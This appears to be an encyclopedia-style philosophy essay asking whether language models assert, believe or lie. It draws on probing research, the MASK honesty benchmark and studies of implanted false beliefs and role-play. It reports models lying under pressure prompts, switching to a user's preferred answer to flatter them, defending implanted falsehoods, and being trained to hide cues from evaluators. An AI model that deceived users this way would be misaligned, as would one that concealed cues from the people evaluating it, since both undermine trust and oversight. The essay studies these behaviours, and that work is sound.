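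Bach and Harnish's account requires human speakers to have an intention that includes the intention that the hearer recognise it. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that nobody could grasp the content of such an intention, because it goes on forever: each attempt to state it in full has to include the whole intention again. If Sperber and Wilson are right, people assert things without having such intentions, and a machine's lack of them would not show that it doesn't assert.

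In 2002, Bernard Williams gave a simpler account of honest speakers. In his view, someone who asserts something either expresses a belief directly or intends the hearer to think that the speaker has that belief. A child who believes it is raining can say so without thinking about what her hearer will make of it. A system without beliefs cannot do the first, and it would have trouble with the second, which again requires an intention about a hearer. Williams's account therefore supports the conclusion that such a system does not assert, but not the first premise as stated, because on his account a liar can assert something without expressing a belief, by intending to seem to have one.

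The encyclopedia objects that some insincere speakers don't even intend to seem to have the belief. Suppose the traveller catches the clerk lying and holds up the timetable, but the clerk keeps repeating that the last train leaves at 23:40. The clerk no longer hopes to convince the traveller that this is true, or even that the clerk believes it, but still seems to be asserting it. If so, speakers can assert without either expressing a belief directly or intending to seem to have one, and a machine's inability to do either doesn't rule out its making assertions.

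Max Black and, later, Donald Davidson suggested that speakers who assert something represent themselves as believing it. This account covers the stubborn clerk, because it doesn't require speakers to hope to persuade the hearer. It also causes the most trouble for the second premise, because people can represent themselves as things they could not possibly be. A fairground performer, for example, can represent himself as three hundred years old. Something unable to believe might likewise be able to represent itself as believing.

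One answer is that a chatbot doesn't represent itself as anything. If someone sticks a "plum jam" label on an empty jar, that person, not the label, represents the jar as containing jam. If a chatbot's sentences are like the label, the chatbot is not representing itself as having a belief. This may be right, but the reason isn't specific to belief, since it would also stop the chatbot from representing itself as being in Paris. The second premise would then rest on a more general claim about what it takes to speak for oneself.

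It is also unclear what "representing oneself" means here. The encyclopedia points out that someone who says "There are black swans" is not also stating that she believes it, so the relevant sense must be weaker than stating. But it must be stronger than the sense in which an actor on stage represents himself as believing his lines, since the audience is not invited to think he believes them. A chatbot that uses the word "I" may invite users to think it believes what it prints, and an on-screen notice that it has no opinions may cancel that invitation. It would be strange, though, if adding a notice meant that the chatbot's statements about train times were no longer assertions.

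Peter Unger and Michael Slote made the stronger claim that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert. If Bernard Williams is right that knowledge does not require belief, then a chatbot without beliefs could correctly represent itself as knowing the time of the last train, provided it can represent itself as anything.

On Mitchell Green's account, the grammatical mood of a sentence can carry a convention for expressing a state of mind, and assertion invokes conventions under which others can represent the speaker as believing the proposition. A chatbot's sentence about the train has the same mood as the clerk's, and the convention belongs to English, not to any one speaker. If using the mood were enough to express a belief, a system without beliefs could express one.

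But Green requires more than this. On his view, as García-Carpintero summarises it in *Assertions in Fictions*, an asserter expresses a belief by using a device that natural or social selection has designed for that purpose, and thereby becomes subject to a norm that penalises insincerity. Because of this penalty, hearers can learn from a sincere speaker's words what the speaker believes. A clerk known for giving false times risks losing the public's trust and perhaps a job.

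A wasp's stripes warn birds of its sting, and many hoverflies have similar stripes but no sting. A chatbot's sentences might likewise copy a human signal of belief without any belief behind them. Even so, Green's account requires that the chatbot lose something by being insincere. Perhaps only something with beliefs can suffer such a loss, but that needs a separate argument, because having beliefs is different from having something to lose.

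The meaning of "expressing a belief" is therefore not enough to defend the second premise. On most of these accounts, the obstacle for a machine is that it lacks something other than beliefs, such as intentions towards a hearer or a stake in being sincere.

### Moorean sentences

A puzzle from the English philosopher G. E. Moore gives the first premise some independent support. In 1942, he pointed out that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The sentence could easily be true, since people forget where they have been. Someone else could say the same thing about Moore without absurdity, and Moore could suppose it for the sake of argument. It is absurd when he asserts it of himself in the present tense. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean.

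Moore's explanation was that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe it. Someone who says "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did" implies in the first half of the sentence that he believes he went, then denies believing it in the second. The two things he asserts are consistent, but the second conflicts with what he implies by asserting the first.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle used the example "I state that p but do not believe that p". As with a promise that the speaker says he doesn't intend to keep, he took the oddity as evidence that the act expresses a state of mind. His version includes the words "I state", so it is harder to explain the oddity away by treating the first half as a joke or a quotation. In the past tense, "I stated that p but did not believe it" is an ordinary confession of a lie. Both halves are true of liars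 while they are lying, but saying the second half would give the lie away. If asserting something did not express a belief in it, it would be hard to explain why denying the belief is so much odder than, say, denying any interest in the subject.

The oddness of Moorean sentences has other possible explanations. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd too. If asserting something represents the speaker as knowing it, and knowing usually involves believing, Moorean sentences would sound odd even if belief had no separate role in assertion.

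The American philosopher Richard Moran's account of sincerity suggests another explanation. In *The Importance of Sincerity*, Putriningrum contrasts this account with the traditional view that a sincere speaker gives the hearer access to a belief. Moran doubts that sincerity can do this reliably, because people are often wrong about what they believe. On his account, a sincere speaker gives the hearer a proposition and takes responsibility for it. A Moorean sentence might then be odd because the speaker vouches for something while giving the hearer a reason not to rely on it.

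If taking responsibility for an assertion were enough for sincerity, a speaker could be sincere while deliberately saying something she disbelieves, provided she was ready to answer for it. Putriningrum therefore reconstructs Moran's view with a second condition, that the assertion must not result from consciously holding back one's actual belief. A system without beliefs would meet this condition trivially because it would have nothing to hold back, so the question would be whether it could take responsibility. Putriningrum argues that the two conditions can conflict even in people, because someone who blurts something out holds nothing back but may not have committed herself to it.

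Moorean sentences also work differently when the speaker is a machine. Suppose a chatbot prints "The last train leaves at 23:40, but as a language model I don't believe this or anything else". A traveller might find this pompous, but probably not absurd, and could sensibly catch the train. One explanation is that the first half isn't an assertion, so it doesn't imply a belief for the second half to deny. Another is that it is an assertion but doesn't express a belief, in which case the first premise is false. The traveller might also take the second half as a standard disclaimer and ignore it. The example doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it suggests that Moore's puzzle depends partly on hearers assuming that the speaker has beliefs.

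### How language models judge Moorean sentences

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity of Moorean sentences. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers ran each model with and without written reasoning before its answer.

The models judged sentences spoken by an imaginary person, so the study cannot show whether a model expresses a belief of its own when it prints an answer. A private citizen can know what an excommunication requires without being able to excommunicate anyone, and a small child can presumably assert that it is raining without being able to judge Moorean sentences. The study can test whether models grasp the connection between asserting and believing, which matters if an asserter has to understand the norms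 of assertion.

Zheng and colleagues began with 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each. The Moorean version added "but I don't believe that", a harmless version added "but that's okay", and a contradictory version added "but it isn't". They told the models that Robin had made the statement sincerely and asked whether it made sense. Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, the same order in which people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences, or inserting other material between their two halves, made no model family more likely to accept them, so the models were probably not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

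The researchers then put the same sentence in a new situation, where a teacher asks students to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment of their own. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because Robin is reading the first half, not asserting it. Two controls checked whether the classroom setting made models more willing to accept any sentence, or any Moorean sentence. The second control was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models accepted each sentence.

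| Sentence in the classroom setting | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, with the first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

For most of the models, then, the judgement depended on whether Robin was asserting the first half or reading it.

The next experiment asked whether the models reach such judgements by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. It used a standard model of conversation, the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works backwards from an utterance to the speaker's situation:

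L(s | M) ∝ P(s) × S(M | s)

Here M is the Moorean sentence and s is a situation that Robin might be in, including her evidence and her beliefs. S(M | s) is the probability that a speaker in that situation would say M, and P(s) is the prior probability of that situation. L(s | M) is the probability that a listener who hears M should give to the situation. If a speaker in some situation would never say M, the right-hand side is zero, and the listener should rule that situation out, however likely it was before.

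Zheng and colleagues obtained the two sides separately, using 50 of the propositions and 12 situations based on suggestions from the models. To measure expectations about speakers, they asked a model to rate how likely Robin was, in each situation, to say each of four things: the proposition, its negation, that she didn't know, and the Moorean sentence. In other prompts, they gave the model Robin's statement and asked it to rate how likely each situation was.

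The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one kind of situation, Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't, because it looks dangerous. Nearly all the models predicted that she would follow her belief and say that it was not safe. A speaker who did the same in Stella's position would deny evolution. Most of the models outside the K2 family also predicted that Robin would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence, many of the same models treated this situation as a likely source of it. Without reasoning, models in the listener role accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out in the speaker role, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they accepted between 27% and 58%.

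To see what the models were doing instead, the researchers examined 1,741 pieces of their written reasoning. When Robin's sentence came without any context, the models named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief in 70% of the pieces, and rejected the sentence on that basis. They never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. In the skywalk case, Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time, though the researchers consider the sentence acceptable in that situation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

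The mismatch between speaker and listener is better evidence for this than the written reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may not reflect how a model reached its answer. But they did not give people the same pair of tasks, so we don't know how consistent human speakers and listeners would be. One could also argue that Robin believes the skywalk is safe and is merely frightened, in which case Haiku was right to call her sentence odd. Larger models may also behave differently from the mostly small ones in the study.

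A model that uses a remembered rule may also understand it to some extent. Most of the models applied the rule when Robin asserted the sentence and relaxed it when she was reading from a worksheet, and knowing when a rule applies is part of understanding it. They may still have learned it in an unusual way. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning about Moorean sentences, though most people who find these sentences absurd have never heard of him.

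## Whether language models have beliefs that their statements can match or contradict

One premise of the argument against machine assertion is that a language model cannot have beliefs. Whether that is true depends partly on what happens inside models and partly on what a belief is. Philosophers give three main accounts of belief.

On the representational account, a belief is a state inside the believer that stands for something and guides what the believer does. A clerk who believes that the last train leaves at 23:40 has such a state and relies on it when answering travellers and deciding when to lock up. On the dispositional account, to have this belief is to be inclined to act and react in certain ways, such as saying "23:40" when someone asks, hurrying at 23:35, and being surprised if the train has already gone, whatever in the clerk's head produces these inclinations. If a chatbot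 gives the right time and plans a journey around it but is never surprised, there may be no clear answer on this account to whether it believes anything about the train.

On a version of interpretationism by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). Bernard Williams's printing machine might well pass this test, which doesn't require the ability to be insincere.

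### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs inside the model for practical reasons, although they accept that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick happens, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it has accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

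Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If models have beliefs at all, true ones should help explain why models perform so well. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, such as which country Paris is in, and on those questions truth correlates with many other properties. A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what is easy to check online, or what most Westerners believe.

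Coherence means that the representation respects logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should treat "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it should also be consistent on sentences joined by "and". Human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein require only a reasonable degree of coherence. Coherence doesn't single out belief either, because a representation of what most Westerners think would also be fairly coherent.

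Uniformity means that researchers can read the representation in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that represented truth differently in every subject might still track the truth, but researchers couldn't identify its beliefs on a subject where they didn't know the right answers. One could object that whether a person believes something doesn't depend on how easily others can find out.

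The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imagined test. A user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's internal state so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation the way people use beliefs. A printed timetable would meet the other criteria fairly well, because it is accurate, coherent and presents every train in the same way.

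### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small separate program that uses numbers from inside the model to classify a sentence as true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, mainly study a Llama model with 32 layers, or stages of processing. At each layer, the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, called activations. Probing has four steps, and Poulis and colleagues carry out the first three.

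1. Collect activations. The researchers feed in sentences whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They record the activations at the final full stop, where the model can have combined information from the whole sentence.
2. Train a classifier on most of the sentences. For the simplest set, Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 of 1,594.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining sentences, then on sentences of other kinds.
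4. Intervene. The researchers change the activations in the way the classifier suggests and see whether the model's output changes.

The classifier that Poulis and colleagues train is

P(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, μ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights learned in training. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers therefore call w a truth direction.

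Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false sentence higher.

A probe's high score might reflect the power of the probe rather than anything in the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing a model's weights with random ones. On statements about animals, all four types of probe scored 1.0 with the original weights but between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones, so the information they detected came from the model's training.

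### What probes have found

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could separate true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein recount that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original data.

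In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction in a model's activations without labelled examples, by searching for one that satisfied a form of coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then used simple linear probes that transferred between topics, and added the intervention step, in which they asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along the truth direction, and checked whether its answer changed. They also found that affirmative and negative sentences about the same cities could have different truth directions.

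Bao and colleagues attribute the trouble with negation mainly to weak models. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Any score above 0.5 counted as success, which is a lenient threshold, but the trend favours the view that more capable models represent truth more coherently.

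The choice of layer also matters. In early layers of their Llama model, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities scored near 0 on negated ones. This would be expected if those layers represent the association between Paris and France but not yet the effect of the word "not". A probe trained the same way on the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

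Poulis and colleagues also found that a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. They tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

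These results count against a single, uniform representation of truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), after finding that probes generally failed on tasks other than the one they were trained on. But a probe can fail on other tasks because it detects a local feature, even if the model also has a general one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that models have both kinds of feature. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on some forms of lying. A probe trained on all the data worked on everything, so a general truth direction did exist.

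They then pushed the model along a direction specific to one domain, which made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing it along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the general direction does well on uniformity but badly on use, and the domain-specific directions do the opposite. If use matters more to belief, as the timetable example suggests, models may have many local belief-like representations and no central one.

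### Implanted facts and adopted roles

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, they wrote a persuasive prompt stating the claim. In another, they trained a Llama model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for facts it had learned normally.

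Both methods got the model to use the false fact, for example when writing code for a smart oven. But the prompted model often abandoned the fact when a second model argued against it, while the trained model usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Absurd facts were harder to implant. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The dispositional account fits this case well because the model has some of the inclinations that go with the belief and lacks others.

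Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing people with outdated views. A model playing Darwin, for instance, may state that a luminiferous aether carries light. They tested 15 historical characters and checked both the model's answers and its truth probes. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity every time, but the probe readings changed little.

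The effects of training the model to play a character depended on the method. The table compares training on 300 answers given in character, a deeper method called Open Character Training, and training that produces emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes harmful well beyond the narrow examples it learned from. The probe shift is on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The other columns show how often the model stood by a false statement when challenged and how often it reasoned from it when answering a later question.

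| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift towards "true" | Stands by the statement | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison with the last row is rough, because its statements concern other subjects, including denials of historical atrocities, but the table still shows that a model's conduct and its probe results don't always match. Open Character Training made the model defend its false statements slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe results less than half as much. On a dispositional account, this would be a fairly strong belief, while on a representational account it would be a weak one at most.

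The two studies seem to disagree about prompts. Slocum and colleagues found that a good prompt made standard truth probes classify most implanted falsehoods as true, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found little change. The results may differ because Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts that presented something as fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues told the model to play a part. If so, the models' internal states partly reflect the difference between being told something and pretending it is true, which would give some support to the view that models have beliefs.

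Tests of this kind become less informative once researchers train models to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to treat any statement placed between special tags in its prompt as something it already knew. After training on 10,000 false facts, it did so with new ones 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9% before training. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tags. It mentioned them less, but they warn that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust. They claim only that the model behaves as if the facts were true, which is how they define "believes."

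### Predicting behaviour from one degree of belief

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder have since tried to do so. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three problems: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

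If a model has a belief about the patient, all 16 responses should reflect it. Smolin and Wilder therefore assumed that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision j depends on it as follows:

logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The constant αⱼ sets the model's baseline tendency to answer yes to that decision, and βⱼ, which must be positive, sets how sharply its answer depends on its belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of responses. Allowing a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate, and these models' answers also depended on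 wording. They were often less likely to act when the choice was framed as a bet, even at equivalent odds.

An interpretationist should take this as good evidence that the best models have beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions like these. A representationalist can object that nobody has shown what inside the model corresponds to z. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

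They also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to the model in a particular conversation. When they let two models reason about a patient's case several times from the same starting point, about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model followed. Two conversations with the same chatbot can therefore end in different degrees of belief about the same patient, so it may be more accurate to ascribe a belief to the model in a particular conversation.

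### Asking neutrally and asking under pressure

If models have something like beliefs, researchers can look for statements that contradict them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known test, which is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that knows a fact and states the opposite is dishonest even though its belief is accurate, while a model that sincerely gets the fact wrong is inaccurate but honest.

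MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer. It applies the kind of pressure a chatbot would face if it had instructions to protect a railway's reputation and a journalist asked whether more than a tenth of the railway's trains ran late last year. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. Another language model then identifies the answer each response gives, and a program compares these answers. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer. Evading the question does not count as lying, nor does any answer when the neutral answers disagree.

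Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 and before. Among the prominent ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. GPT-4o lied on 45%. None of these models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Telling two older Llama models to be honest raised their honesty scores by only about 9 and 12 percentage points. These rates don't describe today's models, but the same method can be used to test them.

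Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more often. The scoring may explain part of the increase in lying. Smaller models more often gave inconsistent answers to neutral prompts, and MASK cannot count a lie where it finds no belief, so a model that answered at random would get a good honesty score.

Ying and colleagues used a similar comparison to study flattery. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they called it a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected these lies, scoring about 0.55, but a probe trained on examples of such lies scored above 0.95. The model's activations thus differed depending on whether it had switched, though not in the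 way they differ between ordinary true and false statements. The difference was larger in chat models than in base models, which suggests that training a model to be an assistant contributes to it.

### Whether the neutral answer is a belief

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether models have beliefs, and define belief for their purposes as a consistent answer given without pressure. One reason to accept this definition is that, for the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined, so a capable model's plain answer is a good guide to what it will do elsewhere. Another is that GPT-4o often admitted to lying when Ren and colleagues asked a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, and its reports of whether it had lied agreed with MASK's classification in 84% of cases. This agreement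 is limited evidence, because a model would give the same reports if it simply generated its neutral answer again and detected the mismatch.

A neutral question is still a prompt, though, so the answer might also be a performance. A model answering plainly could be playing a helpful assistant, just as it plays a press officer under pressure. On this view, neither answer better reflects what the model believes. The role-play experiments count against treating the two answers alike. While the model talked like Darwin, the probe results mostly still matched the modern facts, so some of its statements fit its internal states better than others.

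Those internal states can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3 and measured which answers it represented as factual as they progressed. In one conversation, an AI system gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start, Gemma represented denials that it had conscious experiences as more factual than claims that it had them. By the end this had reversed, though its representations of basic science stayed roughly the same. The reversal also occurred when Gemma had written none of the conversation, but a science fiction story clearly labelled as a story had a much weaker effect.

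MASK can therefore misclassify a statement as a lie when a pressure prompt changes the model's belief instead of leading it to contradict that belief. A clerk who gives the wrong time because a forged timetable changed his mind isn't lying. Ren and colleagues try to avoid such cases by leaving out prompts that claim new evidence, and most of their questions concern well-documented facts, about which a model's beliefs are less likely to change. The problem is greater in long conversations about uncertain subjects.

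One of MASK's six kinds of example doesn't need the neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the system prompt there privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. What MASK calls the model's belief is then only information in its prompt. But a chatbot would usually know about trains in the same way, and if it has the timetable and uses it to answer other questions, it seems fussy to require more for belief.

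The neutral answer therefore counts as a belief in the interpretationist sense when a capable model gives it consistently and acts on it. In the representational sense, it is good but indirect evidence of a belief. Neither result shows that models have everything people have when they believe something. Someone could restate the three-premise argument using a richer notion, such as conscious belief, but would then need to explain why assertion requires it.

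### Lies, mistakes and bullshit

Suppose that the last train leaves at 22:15 and a chatbot prints "23:40". It may have the right timetable but also a prompt that pushes it to mislead travellers, like a clerk who lies. It may have an old timetable, like a clerk who is mistaken. Or it may have no timetable and print a time that sounds right, like a clerk who guesses. Many people call this last case a hallucination, but some philosophers prefer to call it "bullshit".

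In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true so long as it makes the right impression. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this to language models, distinguishing soft bullshit, produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves trying to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to convey truths. They object to calling its errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the system is trying to perceive the world and sometimes fails, when in their view it works the same way whether its output is true or false.

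*The Polite Liar* argues that training with human ratings teaches models to sound confident, because raters tend to mark down refusals and "I don't know". In one exchange from 2024, a user asked a chatbot for the time in Tokyo. It gave the time to the minute, then admitted when questioned that it had no access to a clock. The paper's title is misleading, because the paper diagnoses indifference rather than deception. It defines bullshit as output controlled by the impression it makes on an audience instead of by the evidence, and concludes that there can be bullshit without a bullshitter.

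It also points out that a model may register its own uncertainty without showing it to the user. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer without qualification, a user who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time.

Both arguments infer how a model works from what its developers trained it to do, which is a version of the redescription fallacy and their main weakness. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, tracking the truth can be a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps. Similarly, a model that has to predict encyclopedia articles or satisfy well-informed raters will often do better by representing what is true, and probing studies suggest that models do represent it.

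A defender of the bullshit view can answer that representing the truth isn't the same as caring about it, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the facts. This reply is fair, and it means that evidence about whether a model uses its representations of truth matters more than evidence from probes alone. Ying and colleagues' interventions show that some truth directions affect which answers a model favours. In those areas the output depends partly on what the model represents as true, so the model isn't totally indifferent to truth.

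*The Polite Liar* also exaggerates when it says that the signals used in training don't encode truth at all. Raters often notice errors, and some training checks answers automatically. Williams and Bayne point out that people keep using chatbots for many purposes only because the outputs are informative often enough. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that further training can give a model's outputs the function of describing the world, a false train time is a malfunction, like a wrong thermometer reading, rather than the normal product of a system built without regard for truth.

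The charge of bullshit is strongest when a model gives an answer without any information to base it on, as with the time in Tokyo. Even then, "indifference" may be the wrong word, because a bullshitter could have cared about the truth and chose to care about something else. A system that can't care about anything is indifferent only in the way a dice roll is, and we don't usually call that bullshit. *The Polite Liar* avoids this problem by treating bullshit as a feature of how a system produces text, though it still assumes that the system makes assertions.

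If a lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, the evidence from MASK and from probes makes it reasonable to call some, but not all, false machine statements lies. The evidence is weaker if the definition also requires an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues adopt such a definition, but they build the intention into their scenarios and don't test for it in the model.

### Whether people think a robot can lie

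Ordinary speakers seem less hesitant than philosophers to say that a machine can lie. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer presented people with cases of verbal deception in which the speaker was either a human or a robot. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive and had lied, much as they did for the human, and they blamed the two to a similar extent.

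These findings support Cappelen and Dever's view that people naturally describe machines as speakers, but they don't show that the descriptions are true. People also say that a car doesn't want to start, and participants who read about a deceptive robot may accept, for the sake of the story, that it has the mental states deception requires. The findings are better evidence about the ordinary concept of lying. If that concept applied only to living things or only to humans, participants should have been reluctant to call the robot a liar, and they weren't. A follower of Searle can accept this, because Searle's rules make lying depend on what a speaker believes and intends, and participants who called the robot a liar also thought it meant to deceive.

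## Whether a program can mean what it outputs

In Searle's theory, a speaker must mean something by a sentence before they can be sincere or insincere in uttering it. A clerk who tells a traveller "The last train leaves at 23:40" means something by it whether he is honest or lying, but a parrot that has picked up the sentence from the platform announcements doesn't.

Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, distinguished what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them. Williams and Bayne give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence has its ordinary meaning, but the speaker isn't telling anyone about Chad. A chatbot's sentences might likewise have their ordinary English meaning without anyone meaning anything by them.

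### Grice's analysis and the captured soldier

In 1957 the British philosopher Paul Grice proposed that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Searle illustrates this with two ways of convincing someone that he is French. He could speak French all the time, dress in the French manner and rave about de Gaulle, but a hearer who realized what he was trying to do would become suspicious. If he instead tells her that he is French, she has to recognize his intention, since it is part of her reason for believing him.

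The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns Grice's analysis into a definition of assertion. A clerk who asserts that the last train leaves at 23:40 intends three things:

1. that the traveller believe the train leaves then;
2. that she recognise this intention;
3. that she believe it at least partly because of this intention.

A clerk who leaves a timetable open on the counter for her to find might have only the first of these intentions.

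Searle thought that Grice's analysis of meaning left out the rules of language. He imagined Italian troops capturing an American soldier in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to take him for a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line of poetry that means "Knowest thou the land where the lemon trees bloom?" He recites it, hoping his captors know even less German than he does. He intends them to believe he is a German officer because they recognise that he is trying to tell them so. He therefore satisfies Grice's analysis, but it seems plainly false that he means "I am a German officer" by a line about lemon trees.

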